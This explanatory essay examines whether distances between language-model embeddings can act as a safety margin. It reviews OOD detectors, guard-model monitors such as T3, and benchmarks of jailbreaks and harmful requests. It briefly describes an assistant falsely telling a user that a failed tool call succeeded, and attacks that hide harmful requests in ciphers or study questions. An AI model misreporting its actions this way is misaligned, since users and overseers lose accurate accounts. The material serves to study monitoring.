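# Whether learned embedding distances can measure how near an AI system is to failure

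## Why safety engineering needs a distance to failure and text does not supply one

A safety margin is the gap between the conditions a structure meets in service and the conditions that would break it. Engineers can usually quantify that gap for a bridge or a crane, but there is no agreed way to do so for a large language model, an AI system that answers a typed request (a prompt) with text. Most proposed substitutes treat the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input as points in space, and measure how far a new prompt lies from familiar ones or from a region associated with errors. Others use the probability that the model assigns to a text. Researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers measures how close the model is to failing or only how unusual the text is.

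### The lever

Adding weight to the end of a steel lever increases the stress in the metal, and at some stress the lever breaks. In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), the computer scientist Dick Hamlet used this example to explain why engineers trust a structure they have tested at only a few loads. The structure's behaviour is continuous, which means that engineers can keep the change in stress as small as they like by making the change in load small enough. They therefore test at loads close enough together to infer how the structure behaves between them.

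Continuity alone is not enough, as Hamlet adds, because a continuous curve can still rise sharply between two tests and come down again. Engineers also need something like a Lipschitz condition, which caps how much the output can change per unit of input. Suppose the lever breaks at a stress of 200 units, tests at 20 kg and 30 kg gave stresses of 80 and 120, and the stress can never change by more than 5 units per kilogram. Then no load between the two tests can push the stress above 125. The distance to failure from 30 kg is at least 16 kg, since (200 − 120) / 5 = 16, and engineers can calculate this without breaking this lever.

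Structural engineers do the same with many quantities at once. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes the method. The engineer writes a function of the loads, strengths and dimensions that is positive while the structure performs as wanted and negative once it does not. The boundary between the two is the limit state. The engineer then rescales every uncertain quantity to an average of zero and a spread of one. The reliability index is the distance from the centre to the nearest point on the boundary. *Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, gives the formula linking the index to a probability of failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability* proposes an index of 4.2 for the most common design situation, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per year.

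The method's search can settle on a point that is not the nearest one, or lose accuracy where the boundary bends sharply, and Vrouwenvelder warns that either error may go unnoticed. The targets JCSS proposes leave out human error. Vrouwenvelder calls deliberate human acts "extremely difficult to model", because the person behind them is usually trying to find a load greater than the resistance. Someone who writes prompts to make a model misbehave does much the same.

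### Where software departs from steel

A small change in a program's input can abruptly change its behavior. *Continuity Analysis of Floating Point Software* (Bushnell, 2011) describes an F-22 fighter whose computers all crashed when it crossed the International Date Line in February 2007. They crashed because the software detected that the aircraft's longitude had changed by more than one degree since the last reading. Longitude flips from 180 degrees to minus 180 at the date line, so the number changed by 360 even though the aircraft had moved only a short way. The fault lay partly in the choice of distance, which is also a problem for text.

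Hamlet traces discontinuity in ordinary programs to conditional statements, which have the form "if this holds, do A, otherwise do B". One of Bushnell's examples is a function that returns 0 for every negative number and the cosine of every other number. Its output jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and no number of tests on negative inputs would give any sign of the jump.

A weaker form of smoothness, which Hamlet calls failure continuity, requires only that when a program fails at some input, it also fails at every input within some small distance. Failures then come in clumps, which a tester has a fair chance of hitting if they are large enough. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Littlewood and Strigini (1997) treat a program's possible inputs as points in a space, where the inputs that trigger a given fault form a failure region. Testers do not know where these regions lie, and some are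 minute. They cite an analysis of field data from 1984 in which about 30% of the faults would each have shown up less than once in 5,000 years of use.

Hamlet thought continuity still had a place in software. Flight control and process control have continuous specifications, so engineers' usual habits still apply there. But software is valuable because it can do discontinuous jobs that no other technology can. His examples are chess-playing robots, compilers and other "character-based processors", a description that also fits language models, which read and write characters.

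About eight years later, the computer scientists Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman replied with a method for proving that a given program is continuous. A branch doesn't break continuity if both sides give the same value where they meet. For example, the absolute value of x is x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and the two are equal at zero. Sorting programs are full of branches, yet if every number in a list shifts by at most 1, every entry of the sorted list also shifts by at most 1. *Proving Programs Continuous*, a commentary on this work in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that if a program finds the right square root for 10, 100 and 1,000, a tester has some reason to trust it for the numbers in between, because programmers naturally strive toward continuity.

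The reply works for the programs it covers, but it depends on someone first choosing a sensible distance for the inputs and outputs, and that choice can decide whether a program counts as continuous. A route planner that outputs the length of the shortest route is continuous, because that length changes only slightly when a road gets slightly longer. If it outputs the route itself, the same small change can send the driver through a different town. Unlike numbers, sentences have no obvious distance between them.

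### One letter apart, a thousandfold apart

A patient might type "Can an adult take 500 mg of paracetamol?" or "Can an adult take 500 g of paracetamol?" The questions differ by one letter, but 500 mg is an ordinary tablet and 500 g is half a kilogram. Translating the first question into Greek changes almost every character, but the right answer stays the same.

Text has distances in the mathematical sense. A metric is a rule that gives a distance between any two points. The distance is never negative, is zero only for identical points, is the same in both directions, and is never made shorter by a detour. The smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into another meets all of these conditions, but it has no steady relation to the answer a model ought to give. A single edit can change the right answer from yes to no. The 16 kg came from a cap on the rate of change, and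 a cap loose enough to allow that flip within one edit yields no margin.

The textbook definition of continuity doesn't help either, because every program that reads text meets it by default. Typed text changes by whole characters, so an arbitrarily small change to it is no change at all. Even the F-22's software would have counted as continuous if it had received longitude as a string of letters.

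In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) consider whether methods for verifying conventional software could carry over to language models. Automatic generation of test cases relies on some ordering of the inputs, and they observe that "it is hard to define the ordering between two texts". They add that the models are too large to explore from the inside and that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. This variation complicates the idea of failure regions, for which Littlewood and Strigini define an input so broadly that the same input always gives the same output. For a model that picks its words partly at random, it makes more sense to give each prompt a probability of failure than to label it pass or fail.

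### Measuring the model's version of the text

The proposed remedy is to measure distances between the numbers a model computes from texts, rather than between the texts' characters. A language model converts text into numbers, then passes them through a series of stages called layers. At each layer the input is a long list of numbers, called its embedding or representation. Anyone with access to the model can read that list as the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions. Training shapes the numbers to help the model predict text, and inputs that call for similar treatment tend to end up close together. In the favourable case, the English question and its Greek translation are close together, while the questions about 500 mg and 500 g are well apart.

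The units "mg" and "g" appear in much the same sentences, so a representation learned from such sentences could easily place them close together. How far apart they are can be established only by measuring the distance in each model and at each layer.

Verification researchers were already working in spaces of this kind on smaller language models. Huang and colleagues describe one method that takes each word's synonyms and its nearest neighbours among learned word vectors, forms the sentences that such swaps allow, and trains a classifier whose prediction provably stays the same for all of them. Another method computes upper and lower bounds on a "maximal safe radius" around a text, the distance within which replacing a word with a plausible alternative cannot change the prediction. This is the closest thing in the survey to the lever's 16 kg. Huang and colleagues add that such methods do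 not scale to large language models. More computing power would not remove a second limitation, which is that a prediction can stay the same throughout the radius and still be wrong. If a model wrongly approves the 500 g dose, a large safe radius only means that it will also approve the dose when the request is reworded.

Representing text as a point restores some continuity, because a network's layers consist mostly of continuous operations. But Hamlet's caveat still applies, and without a usable limit on the rate of change, continuity provides no safety margin. The model also has to choose one word over another at the end of the process, and that choice is a conditional statement, so a small change in the input can still change the output abruptly.

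### What counts as failure, and how to grade a score

A nearness-to-failure score is a number computed for an input without knowing the outcome, and it should rise as failure becomes more likely. Failure here means the model's own wrong behaviour, such as a false answer or compliance with a harmful request. Engineers use the word about as broadly. In its guidance on geotechnical structures, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) notes that failure may refer to any unintended behaviour, including excessive deformation, and need not mean collapse.

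A distance also needs a starting point. For a language model, this is usually a reference set, a sample of ordinary inputs. An input from a different source than the reference or training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD. For example, if the reference set consists of news articles, a hospital record is OOD.

Researchers mostly evaluate such scores with two metrics, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (a failure, say) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. FPR@95 is the share of negative cases that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of positive cases, so lower is better.

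AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose a researcher scores 20 prompts that a model got wrong and 100 that it got right. Eighteen of the wrong ones score above every right one, the nineteenth scores above 60 of the right ones, and the last scores above only 10. Of the 2,000 possible pairs of a wrong prompt and a right one, the wrong one scores higher in 1,800 + 60 + 10 = 1,870, so AUROC is 0.935, which sounds excellent. To catch 95% of the failures, or 19 out of 20, the researcher has to lower the threshold to the nineteenth prompt's score. That also flags 40 of the 100 correct answers, so FPR@95 is 40%.

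### Four tests for a candidate

A score that is to do for a language model what the 16 kg does for the lever has to meet four requirements:

1. It ranks inputs by their chance of failure, so that prompts with higher scores go wrong more often.
2. It works before anyone has seen the failure. The warning comes ahead of the wrong answer, and it also comes for kinds of failure of which nobody has yet collected examples.
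3. One threshold keeps its meaning in new conditions: a score that marked the edge of safe use last month, or in English, still marks it with new users or in another language.
4. Someone can turn the score into a failure rate.

The lever does well on all of them. Stress rises with load, the engineer learns the margin while the metal is still intact, the breaking stress stays constant as long as the steel is the same, and the engineer can convert the reliability index into a yearly probability of failure.

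AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the prompts. Suppose every score in the example above rises by the same large amount in a new setting. The order of the prompts stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.935, but the old threshold now flags everything. FPR@95 would also miss the problem if the researcher resets the threshold on the new data before computing it. Neither figure depends on how common failures are, so neither can serve as a failure rate. Calculating a failure rate requires what Littlewood and Strigini call the operational profile, the probability of each input in actual use. They point out that the same operating system has very different reliability for different users because their operational profiles differ.

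### Unusual, harmful, or about to go wrong

Much of the confusion about these scores comes from failing to distinguish whether an input is unusual, whether it is harmful, and whether the model will fail on it. A few invented cases show how the answers to these questions can differ.

| Prompt and response | Unusual input? | Harmful input? | Model fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A riddle in a rare dialect, which the model solves | Yes | No | No |
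| A plainly worded request for help with stalking someone, which the model refuses | No | Yes | No |
| An everyday question about a local holiday, which the model answers wrongly | No | No | Yes |
| A harmful request in a home-made cipher, which the model carries out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A detector of unusual inputs raises a false alarm on the riddle and misses the holiday question. A detector of harmful inputs flags the stalking request, which the model handled well, and also misses the holiday question. Huang and colleagues cover monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs, attacks and output failures in separate sections of their survey.

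Experiments do not always distinguish between strangeness, harm and failure. If a researcher tests a score only on successful cipher attacks and on ordinary questions that the model answered correctly, a detector of any one of the three could reach an AUROC of 1. To find out which one the score detects, the researcher also has to test it on strange but harmless riddles that the model answers correctly, harmful requests that it refuses, and ordinary questions, such as one about a holiday, that it answers wrongly.

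## The case for measuring distance from ordinary inputs

Some researchers treat an unusual input as a warning in itself. They reason that a model is reliable only where its training data were plentiful, so its chance of failing should grow with an input's distance from ordinary data. Critics object that this distance measures something other than nearness to failure, but the approach has the clear advantage that engineers can measure from a set of ordinary inputs without first collecting examples of failure.

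### Why distance should warn of failure

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data, so it does nothing to correct errors on inputs that never appear there. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) concludes that training gives a model no incentive to make well-calibrated predictions on such inputs, where confidence matches how often the predictions are right. The model may still handle these inputs correctly, but its success in training gives no assurance that it will.

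*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to guard models, classifiers that label conversations as safe or unsafe. In one example, an AI assistant can call outside software, such as a to-do list. Every call in the guard model's training data succeeds, and every conversation with such a call is labelled safe. When a call fails in use and the assistant falsely tells the user that it worked, the guard model still labels the conversation safe, because it has learned that these calls are safe. A detector that checks only for resemblance to the training data can flag the conversation, because the error message is new.

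Feng and colleagues tested this on seven kinds of misbehaviour that they had kept out of the guard model's training. Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and on perplexity (how improbable a model finds a text) modestly raised the average share of failures caught, from 39% to 45%, with few false alarms on ordinary conversations. Feng and colleagues accept that many unusual conversations are harmless, but argue that developers can add harmless ones to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. They also argue that some false alarms may be acceptable if the detector catches a catastrophe.

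Proponents don't claim that distance catches every failure. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library of uncertainty scores, reports that distance-based scores need little compute and are good at spotting out-of-distribution inputs, but can't spot an ambiguous question on a familiar subject. They also require the model's training data. Most people outside the company that built the model can't access that data, so they measure from a reference set they choose themselves.

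### Four ways to measure

Cosine distance treats two embeddings as arrows from the origin and compares their directions. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions. It is not strictly a metric, because two different embeddings can be 0 apart, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) are, and because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Two arrows at a right angle are 1 apart, but the distances from each to an arrow halfway between them add up to only about 0.59. This matters little in practice, because if the engineer first scales every embedding to length one, the squared straight-line distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and both pick the same neighbours.

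A detector has to compare a new embedding with a whole reference set, while cosine distance compares only two points. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the new embedding is from the k-th closest member of the set. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) writes this as ‖z − z_k‖, where z is the new embedding and z_k is its k-th nearest neighbour, both scaled to length one. Setting k above 1 prevents a single stray reference text from making everything near it look ordinary. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the reference data, but the detector has to store and search all of it.

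Mahalanobis distance replaces the reference set with a summary: its centre μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The squared distance of an embedding z is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the reference set is centred at (0, 0) with a variance of 100 along the first axis, 1 along the second, and no correlation between them. The point (10, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the centre, and (0, 5) is at a distance of 5. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 10² / 100 = 1 and 5² / 1 = 25, so (0, 5) is farther by this measure. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation out, which is unremarkable, while (0, 5) is five standard deviations out along an axis where the data vary little.

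The reliability index in structural engineering uses a similar rescaling, but it measures the distance to the limit state, a boundary that the Mahalanobis formula does not include.

Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, many of which don't help to tell familiar inputs from foreign ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a network trained on one collection of small photographs and tested on a similar collection with different classes. The foreign images differed from the familiar ones in the 120 directions where the reference data varied most. In the remaining directions the two were alike, but those directions still added to the total distance and obscured the difference, so the AUROC was only 0.75.

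Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, works when the reference data fall into classes. For each class, they take the squared distance to that class's centre and subtract the squared distance to the centre of all the data, ignoring classes. The score is the smallest of these differences. For example, a company's reference set might hold equal numbers of questions about billing and delivery. The billing questions are centred at (−10, 0) and the delivery questions at (10, 0), each class with a variance of 1 along both axes. The variance of the whole set along the first axis is then 101. The table compares an oddly punctuated delivery question with one partway between the two topics.

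| New question | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, odd punctuation: (10, 5) | 25 | 26 | −1 |
| Between topics: (6, 0) | 16 | 0.4 | 15.6 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the odd punctuation as stranger. Relative distance reverses the order because the punctuation is equally odd for the class and the whole set, so its effect cancels out. Using relative distance raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the photographs, and from 0.75 to 0.92 in a test of whether a language model's embeddings could pick out requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle. The advantage disappeared once Ren and colleagues had trained the language model further on the assistant's own requests. Plain distance then reached 0.979 and relative distance 0.976.

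A relative distance can be negative, so it isn't a metric either. It also needs real classes, since with only one class the two terms are equal and every input scores zero.

Results with Mahalanobis distance vary a good deal from one model to another. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace this variation to differences in embedding length and find that scaling all embeddings to length one consistently improves detection across 44 image models.

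### Pre-trained models and where a text comes from

In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues showed that even an older language model can sharply separate texts by source. Researchers had usually fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the reference data before measuring distances, but Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, without fine-tuning. They compared a reference set of newsgroup posts with seven other datasets, including image captions and film reviews. On six of the seven, both nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 1.000. For those six, a threshold set to accept 95% of the newsgroup posts rejected every text from the other datasets.

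Uppaal and colleagues also drew both sets of texts from the same source, a single collection of news items, using some topics as the reference set and the rest as the foreign texts. AUROC fell to 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and to 0.55, close to guessing, for Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning raised these to about 0.93 and 0.88, although it had made detection worse when the sources differed.

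Before fine-tuning, the embeddings reflected a text's source much more strongly than its topic. The centres of the 20 newsgroup topics were on average about 1.5 degrees apart before fine-tuning and about 91 degrees apart afterwards.

### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent version of the argument in *Trust The Typical*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They describe current safety filters as a cat-and-mouse game in which defenders learn to recognize known attacks and attackers invent new ones. Their system, T3, learns only what safe prompts look like. On their conference poster, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues write that T3 is meant to answer the question "Does this still look like typical safe usage?"

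"Typical" has a technical meaning here, which a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely result of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but that will almost certainly never occur. Almost every sequence that does occur has about 600 heads, and those sequences make up the typical set. Similarly, if a point has 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, the most likely position is the centre, but almost all points lie about 32 away from it (the square root of 1,024), and 90% of them are within about 1.2 of that distance. The data form a thin shell around an empty middle. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts. A prompt can therefore be unusual because it is too close to the centre, but a plain Mahalanobis score would count it as ordinary.

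T3 takes its measurements from neighbourhoods instead, using a method first developed for images in *Forte*. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn a prompt into an embedding of length one. Around every reference prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches to that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Around every new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It then computes four statistics:

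- Precision is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any reference prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density counts how many reference balls contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference prompt falls inside the new prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 4, and k is 1. Their balls have radii of 1, 1, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 2.5 is inside the balls around 2 and 4, so precision is 1 and density is 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the nearest other new prompt is at 3.5, the new prompt's own ball has a radius of 1 and contains one reference prompt, so recall is 0.25 and coverage is 1. If the nearest other new prompt is at 2.6 instead, the radius shrinks to 0.1 and recall and coverage both drop to 0, even though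 the prompt and the reference set are the same.

Four statistics from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts and scores a new prompt by how far it departs from them. Ganguly and colleagues tried two standard tools for this, a Gaussian mixture model and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal cases. They also prove that, in large samples, average coverage is highest only when new and reference prompts come from the same distribution. The proof concerns averages over many prompts, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single one.

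The main reference set held about 40,000 prompts, and T3's training data included no harmful examples. The paper's main text names Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as sources of everyday instructions and conversations. The appendix adds a fourth source, hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which creates a problem discussed later.

### From offensive tweets to plainly worded requests

The table gives T3's results on 14 test sets, with two simpler distances for comparison. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the mixture model and the second for the support vector machine.

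| Test set | Harmful texts | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR@95, as printed | Nearest-neighbour AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Tweets | 0.99 / 0.99 | 2.5% / 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Davidson | Tweets | 0.99 / 0.99 | 3.7% / 3.5% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| HatEval | Tweets | 0.98 / 0.99 | 4.5% / 4.1% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Web text | 0.93 / 0.97 | 18.1% / 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
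| Civil Comments | Comments on news sites | 0.92 / 0.97 | 20.8% / 17.2% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| HASOC | Social media posts | 0.92 / 0.96 | 20.2% / 18.6% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| HILL | Requests posed as study questions | 0.98 / 0.98 | 4.3% / 4.3% | – | – |
| AdvBench | Requests | 0.97 / 0.96 | 15.8% / 17.3% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| OR-Bench | Requests | 0.91 / 0.93 | 22.2% / 25.2% | – | – |
| JailbreakBench | Requests | 0.76 / 0.86 | 53.6% / 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
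| HarmBench | Requests | 0.76 / 0.81 | 67.0% / 58.5% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| MaliciousInstruct | Requests | 0.83 / 0.76 | 59.0% / 68.0% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | Requests | 0.73 / 0.61 | 78.5% / 87.6% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | Requests | 0.68 / 0.58 | 81.4% / 87.6% | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a rate of false alarms on safe prompts, but the figures they report are almost certainly the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold accepts 95% of the safe ones. The HILL test had 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and the reported 4.35% is 2 out of 46, while no whole number out of 250 gives 4.35%. On OR-Bench, 22.17% is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but it doesn't match any whole number of the 1,500 safe ones, since 332 would give 22.13% and 333 would give 22.20%. The reversal doesn't affect AUROC. On this reading, T3 missed 2% of the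 offensive tweets in OffensEval while flagging 5% of safe prompts, which is still very good.

The mix-up matters more for OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that chatbots tend to refuse needlessly. Ganguly and colleagues present 22% as evidence that T3 raises fewer false alarms than most other methods. If 22% is the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed, it isn't a false-alarm rate, although T3 still ranks these prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.93.

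On the toxicity sets, T3 clearly beats most of its rivals. For OffensEval, Ganguly and colleagues compare its 2% with 75% for DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline, but the guard model PolyGuard and Google's Perspective API both did better than DuoGuard, at 53% and 52%. On Civil Comments, Perspective was slightly ahead of T3, at 0.971 against 0.968. BeaverTails and XSTest contain plainly worded requests, the kind of harmful prompt that looks most like an ordinary one. On these sets DuoGuard, which was trained on harmful examples, scored 0.85 and 0.84, well above T3.

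T3 did no better than chance on pairs of responses from hh-rlhf. Each pair answers the same prompt, and human raters chose one response and rejected the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They say the methods failed because the supposedly safe responses contain a lot of toxic material, such as lists of profanities, and because the responses in a pair may differ by a single word. The chosen and rejected responses had a cosine similarity above 0.95. They conclude that T3 works only with a properly curated reference set, and that classifiers trained on harmful examples also depend on their training data.

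That explanation of the failure is fair, but it narrows the original claim. An operator no longer needs a list of harms but does need to know that the reference set is free of them. The appendix lists hh-rlhf itself as one of the sources of T3's safe prompts. A cleaner reference set also wouldn't help when two texts are almost identical but only one is dangerous, as with the questions about 500 mg and 500 g of paracetamol.

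### Detectors that point the wrong way

Several of the AUROC figures are below 0.5. On XSTest, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.23, which means the safe prompt was farther from ordinary inputs than the harmful one in 77% of pairs. This is worse than having no detector, because blocking the highest-scoring prompts will mostly block harmless ones.

Reversing the score would raise 0.23 to 0.77 but lower the 0.73 on OffensEval to 0.27. To know whether to reverse it, an operator would have to know in advance which kind of harm was coming, and measuring distance was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

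A likely cause is that many harmful requests are short and conventional. "How do I pick a lock?" has the same form as many ordinary questions, while real safe prompts include pasted documents, computer code and half-finished thoughts. A harmful request can therefore lie closer to the centre than most safe prompts do. This may also explain part of T3's success on AdvBench, where it scored 0.97 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.27. T3 learns the normal range of its statistics, so it can flag prompts that are unusually close to safe prompts as well as those that are unusually far away.

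Some of the comparisons are also unfair to the older methods. T3's safe prompts have no classes, so to compute relative Mahalanobis distance, Ganguly and colleagues used a random part of the reference set as the class and the whole set as the background. The two have nearly the same centre and spread, so subtracting one distance from the other leaves mostly noise. That baseline's poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how relative distance performs where real classes exist. However, plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance didn't need this workaround, and they also fell below 0.5.

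### Harm or house style?

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful texts come from different datasets. The safe texts are instructions to a chatbot, while the harmful texts in the toxicity tests are tweets, comments and scraps of web text. A detector could therefore do very well on OffensEval by recognizing tweets, without detecting hatred at all. The results of Uppaal and colleagues show that embeddings are good at telling texts from different datasets apart.

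The table fits that suspicion. T3 does best on tweets and worst on requests that share the form of its reference prompts. AdvBench and HILL are exceptions, but each has a style of its own. Most AdvBench prompts are similarly phrased commands, and a single method produced all 46 HILL prompts, which disguise harmful requests as study questions. Ganguly and colleagues take the HILL result as evidence that T3 can detect disguised harmful requests. To show that, they would have to run T3 on harmless study questions in the same format and find that it doesn't flag them.

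The WildGuardMix dataset labels each prompt as harmful or not, so its harmless prompts could have served as such a control. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 on the part labelled by people, but the safe prompts in that test came from the usual mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, not from WildGuardMix.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from OR-Bench, where the safe and harmful prompts belong to the same benchmark. T3 used 3,500 of the safe prompts as its reference set and still scored 0.91 to 0.93, while the best of the older distance methods scored 0.79. The two groups may differ in wording as well as in harm, but T3 must have detected something other than which dataset a prompt came from. Differences in style could therefore explain much of the success on tweets and comments, but probably not all of T3's results.

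T3 also works better when many similar texts are scored together, because two of its statistics, recall and coverage, depend on a prompt's neighbours among the other new prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed them, the FPR@95 rose from 0.1% to 22.5% on OffensEval and from 1.6% to 33.4% on Civil Comments. In a file of offensive tweets, each tweet has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains no reference prompts. A single hostile message among ordinary requests would probably have a larger ball and look more normal. T3 can run on live traffic, where it slowed text generation by only 1.5% to 6%, but a threshold can't have a fixed meaning there because each prompt's score depends on what other users send.

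The choice of encoder matters just as much. Larger encoders made the support-vector version much worse on OffensEval, though they are presumably better models of language. Its FPR@95 rose from 2% to 41% with an encoder of 4 billion parameters, and to 40% with one of 8 billion.

Style is also a problem for the claim that T3 works equally well in more than 14 languages after training only on English. On two multilingual benchmarks, the support-vector version had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.982 in every language. Ganguly and colleagues infer that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in all of them. But the safe prompts came from one dataset and the harmful prompts from two others, so a detector that only told the datasets apart would be just as consistent across languages. Ganguly and colleagues did not test whether T3 also flags a harmless question in Japanese. Feng and colleagues'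 benchmark includes a control of this kind, 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

Another reason to doubt that distances mean the same thing across languages is that embeddings tend to work better for languages with more text in a widely used training corpus, as *ALEE* (2026) found in an evaluation of 14 text encoders. If models are unreliable in languages with little training data, the embeddings used to detect this are likely to be less reliable there too.

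### When the test is the model's own mistakes

The T3 benchmarks don't record whether a chatbot would have refused the harmful texts. To show that distance predicts a model's own errors, an experiment has to record those errors. This is simple in image classification because every picture has a right answer.

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) applies a method called Embedding Density to six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The method uses separate encoders to embed all the training images, then counts how many lie within a set distance of each new image. If there are enough, it keeps the classifier's prediction, and otherwise it discards it. The method doesn't retrain the classifier or use the classifier's confidence scores.

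They tuned the settings on three-quarters of ImageNet-V2, a newer collection that closely resembles ImageNet. They tested on the rest and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. A stricter distance limit keeps fewer predictions, so they averaged the accuracy over limits that kept from 10% to 100% of the images. With the best encoder, the largest classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose from 70% to an average of about 83%, which closes 45% of the gap to a perfect score. On ObjectNet it rose from 27% to about 43%, or 21% of the gap, though this share varied widely between subsets of the data.

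These results support the basic claim that predictions far from the training data are wrong more often. They also show that detecting unusual images and detecting mistakes are different tasks. Kazanskii and Kasianov used the same kind of distance to separate new images from ImageNet ones. On ImageNet-V2 it was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59, yet it closed more of the accuracy gap there than on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet it separated the new images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but more than half of the predictions it kept were wrong on average.

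## The case for a distance fitted to one kind of failure

An embedding reflects a text's source, topic, language and style, and most of this is unrelated to whether the model is about to make a particular mistake. Some researchers conclude that a useful distance must be measured only along the few directions in representation space that matter for one kind of failure. They find those directions by training on labelled examples of the failure, or by calculating which changes to an embedding would change the model's output.

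*Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for the premise. It reports that the information separating hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) from sound text occupies far fewer dimensions than the full embedding. Compressing the representations improved detection with two language models. The gains were largest for dialogue and summaries and smallest for questions that came with a passage of evidence, where checking for shared words was almost enough to detect hallucinations.

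### Distance to a decision boundary

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has a list of weights w and a constant b, called the bias. It scores the token by computing w·z + b, where z is the final embedding and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, its choice between two tokens switches where their scores are equal. Those points form a flat boundary, and the distance from z to that boundary is

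|(w₁ − w₂)·z + (b₁ − b₂)| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

Suppose w₁ − w₂ = (3, 4), z = (2, 1) and the biases are equal. The top of the fraction is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 and the length of (3, 4) is 5, so the distance is 2. Moving z two units straight towards the boundary takes it to (0.8, −0.6), where the scores tie. Moving z along the perpendicular direction (4, −3) doesn't change the gap between the two scores. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, z can move along 4,095 independent directions without affecting the choice between a given pair of tokens.

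This distance resembles the lever's 16 kg, because no shift of z shorter than 2 can make the second token overtake the first. It also needs no reference set or examples of failure. But the boundary lies between two tokens that may both be right or both be wrong. A model that gives "big" and "large" nearly equal probability is close to a boundary even when either word would be fine, and a model that gives a false date high probability may be far from every boundary.

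### From image classifiers to wrong answers

Litian Liu and Yao Qin introduced a score based on this distance in 2024 to help image classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of image, which tend to lie closer to the boundaries. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues applied the score to language models in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (ICML 2026), counting any incorrect response as a hallucination.

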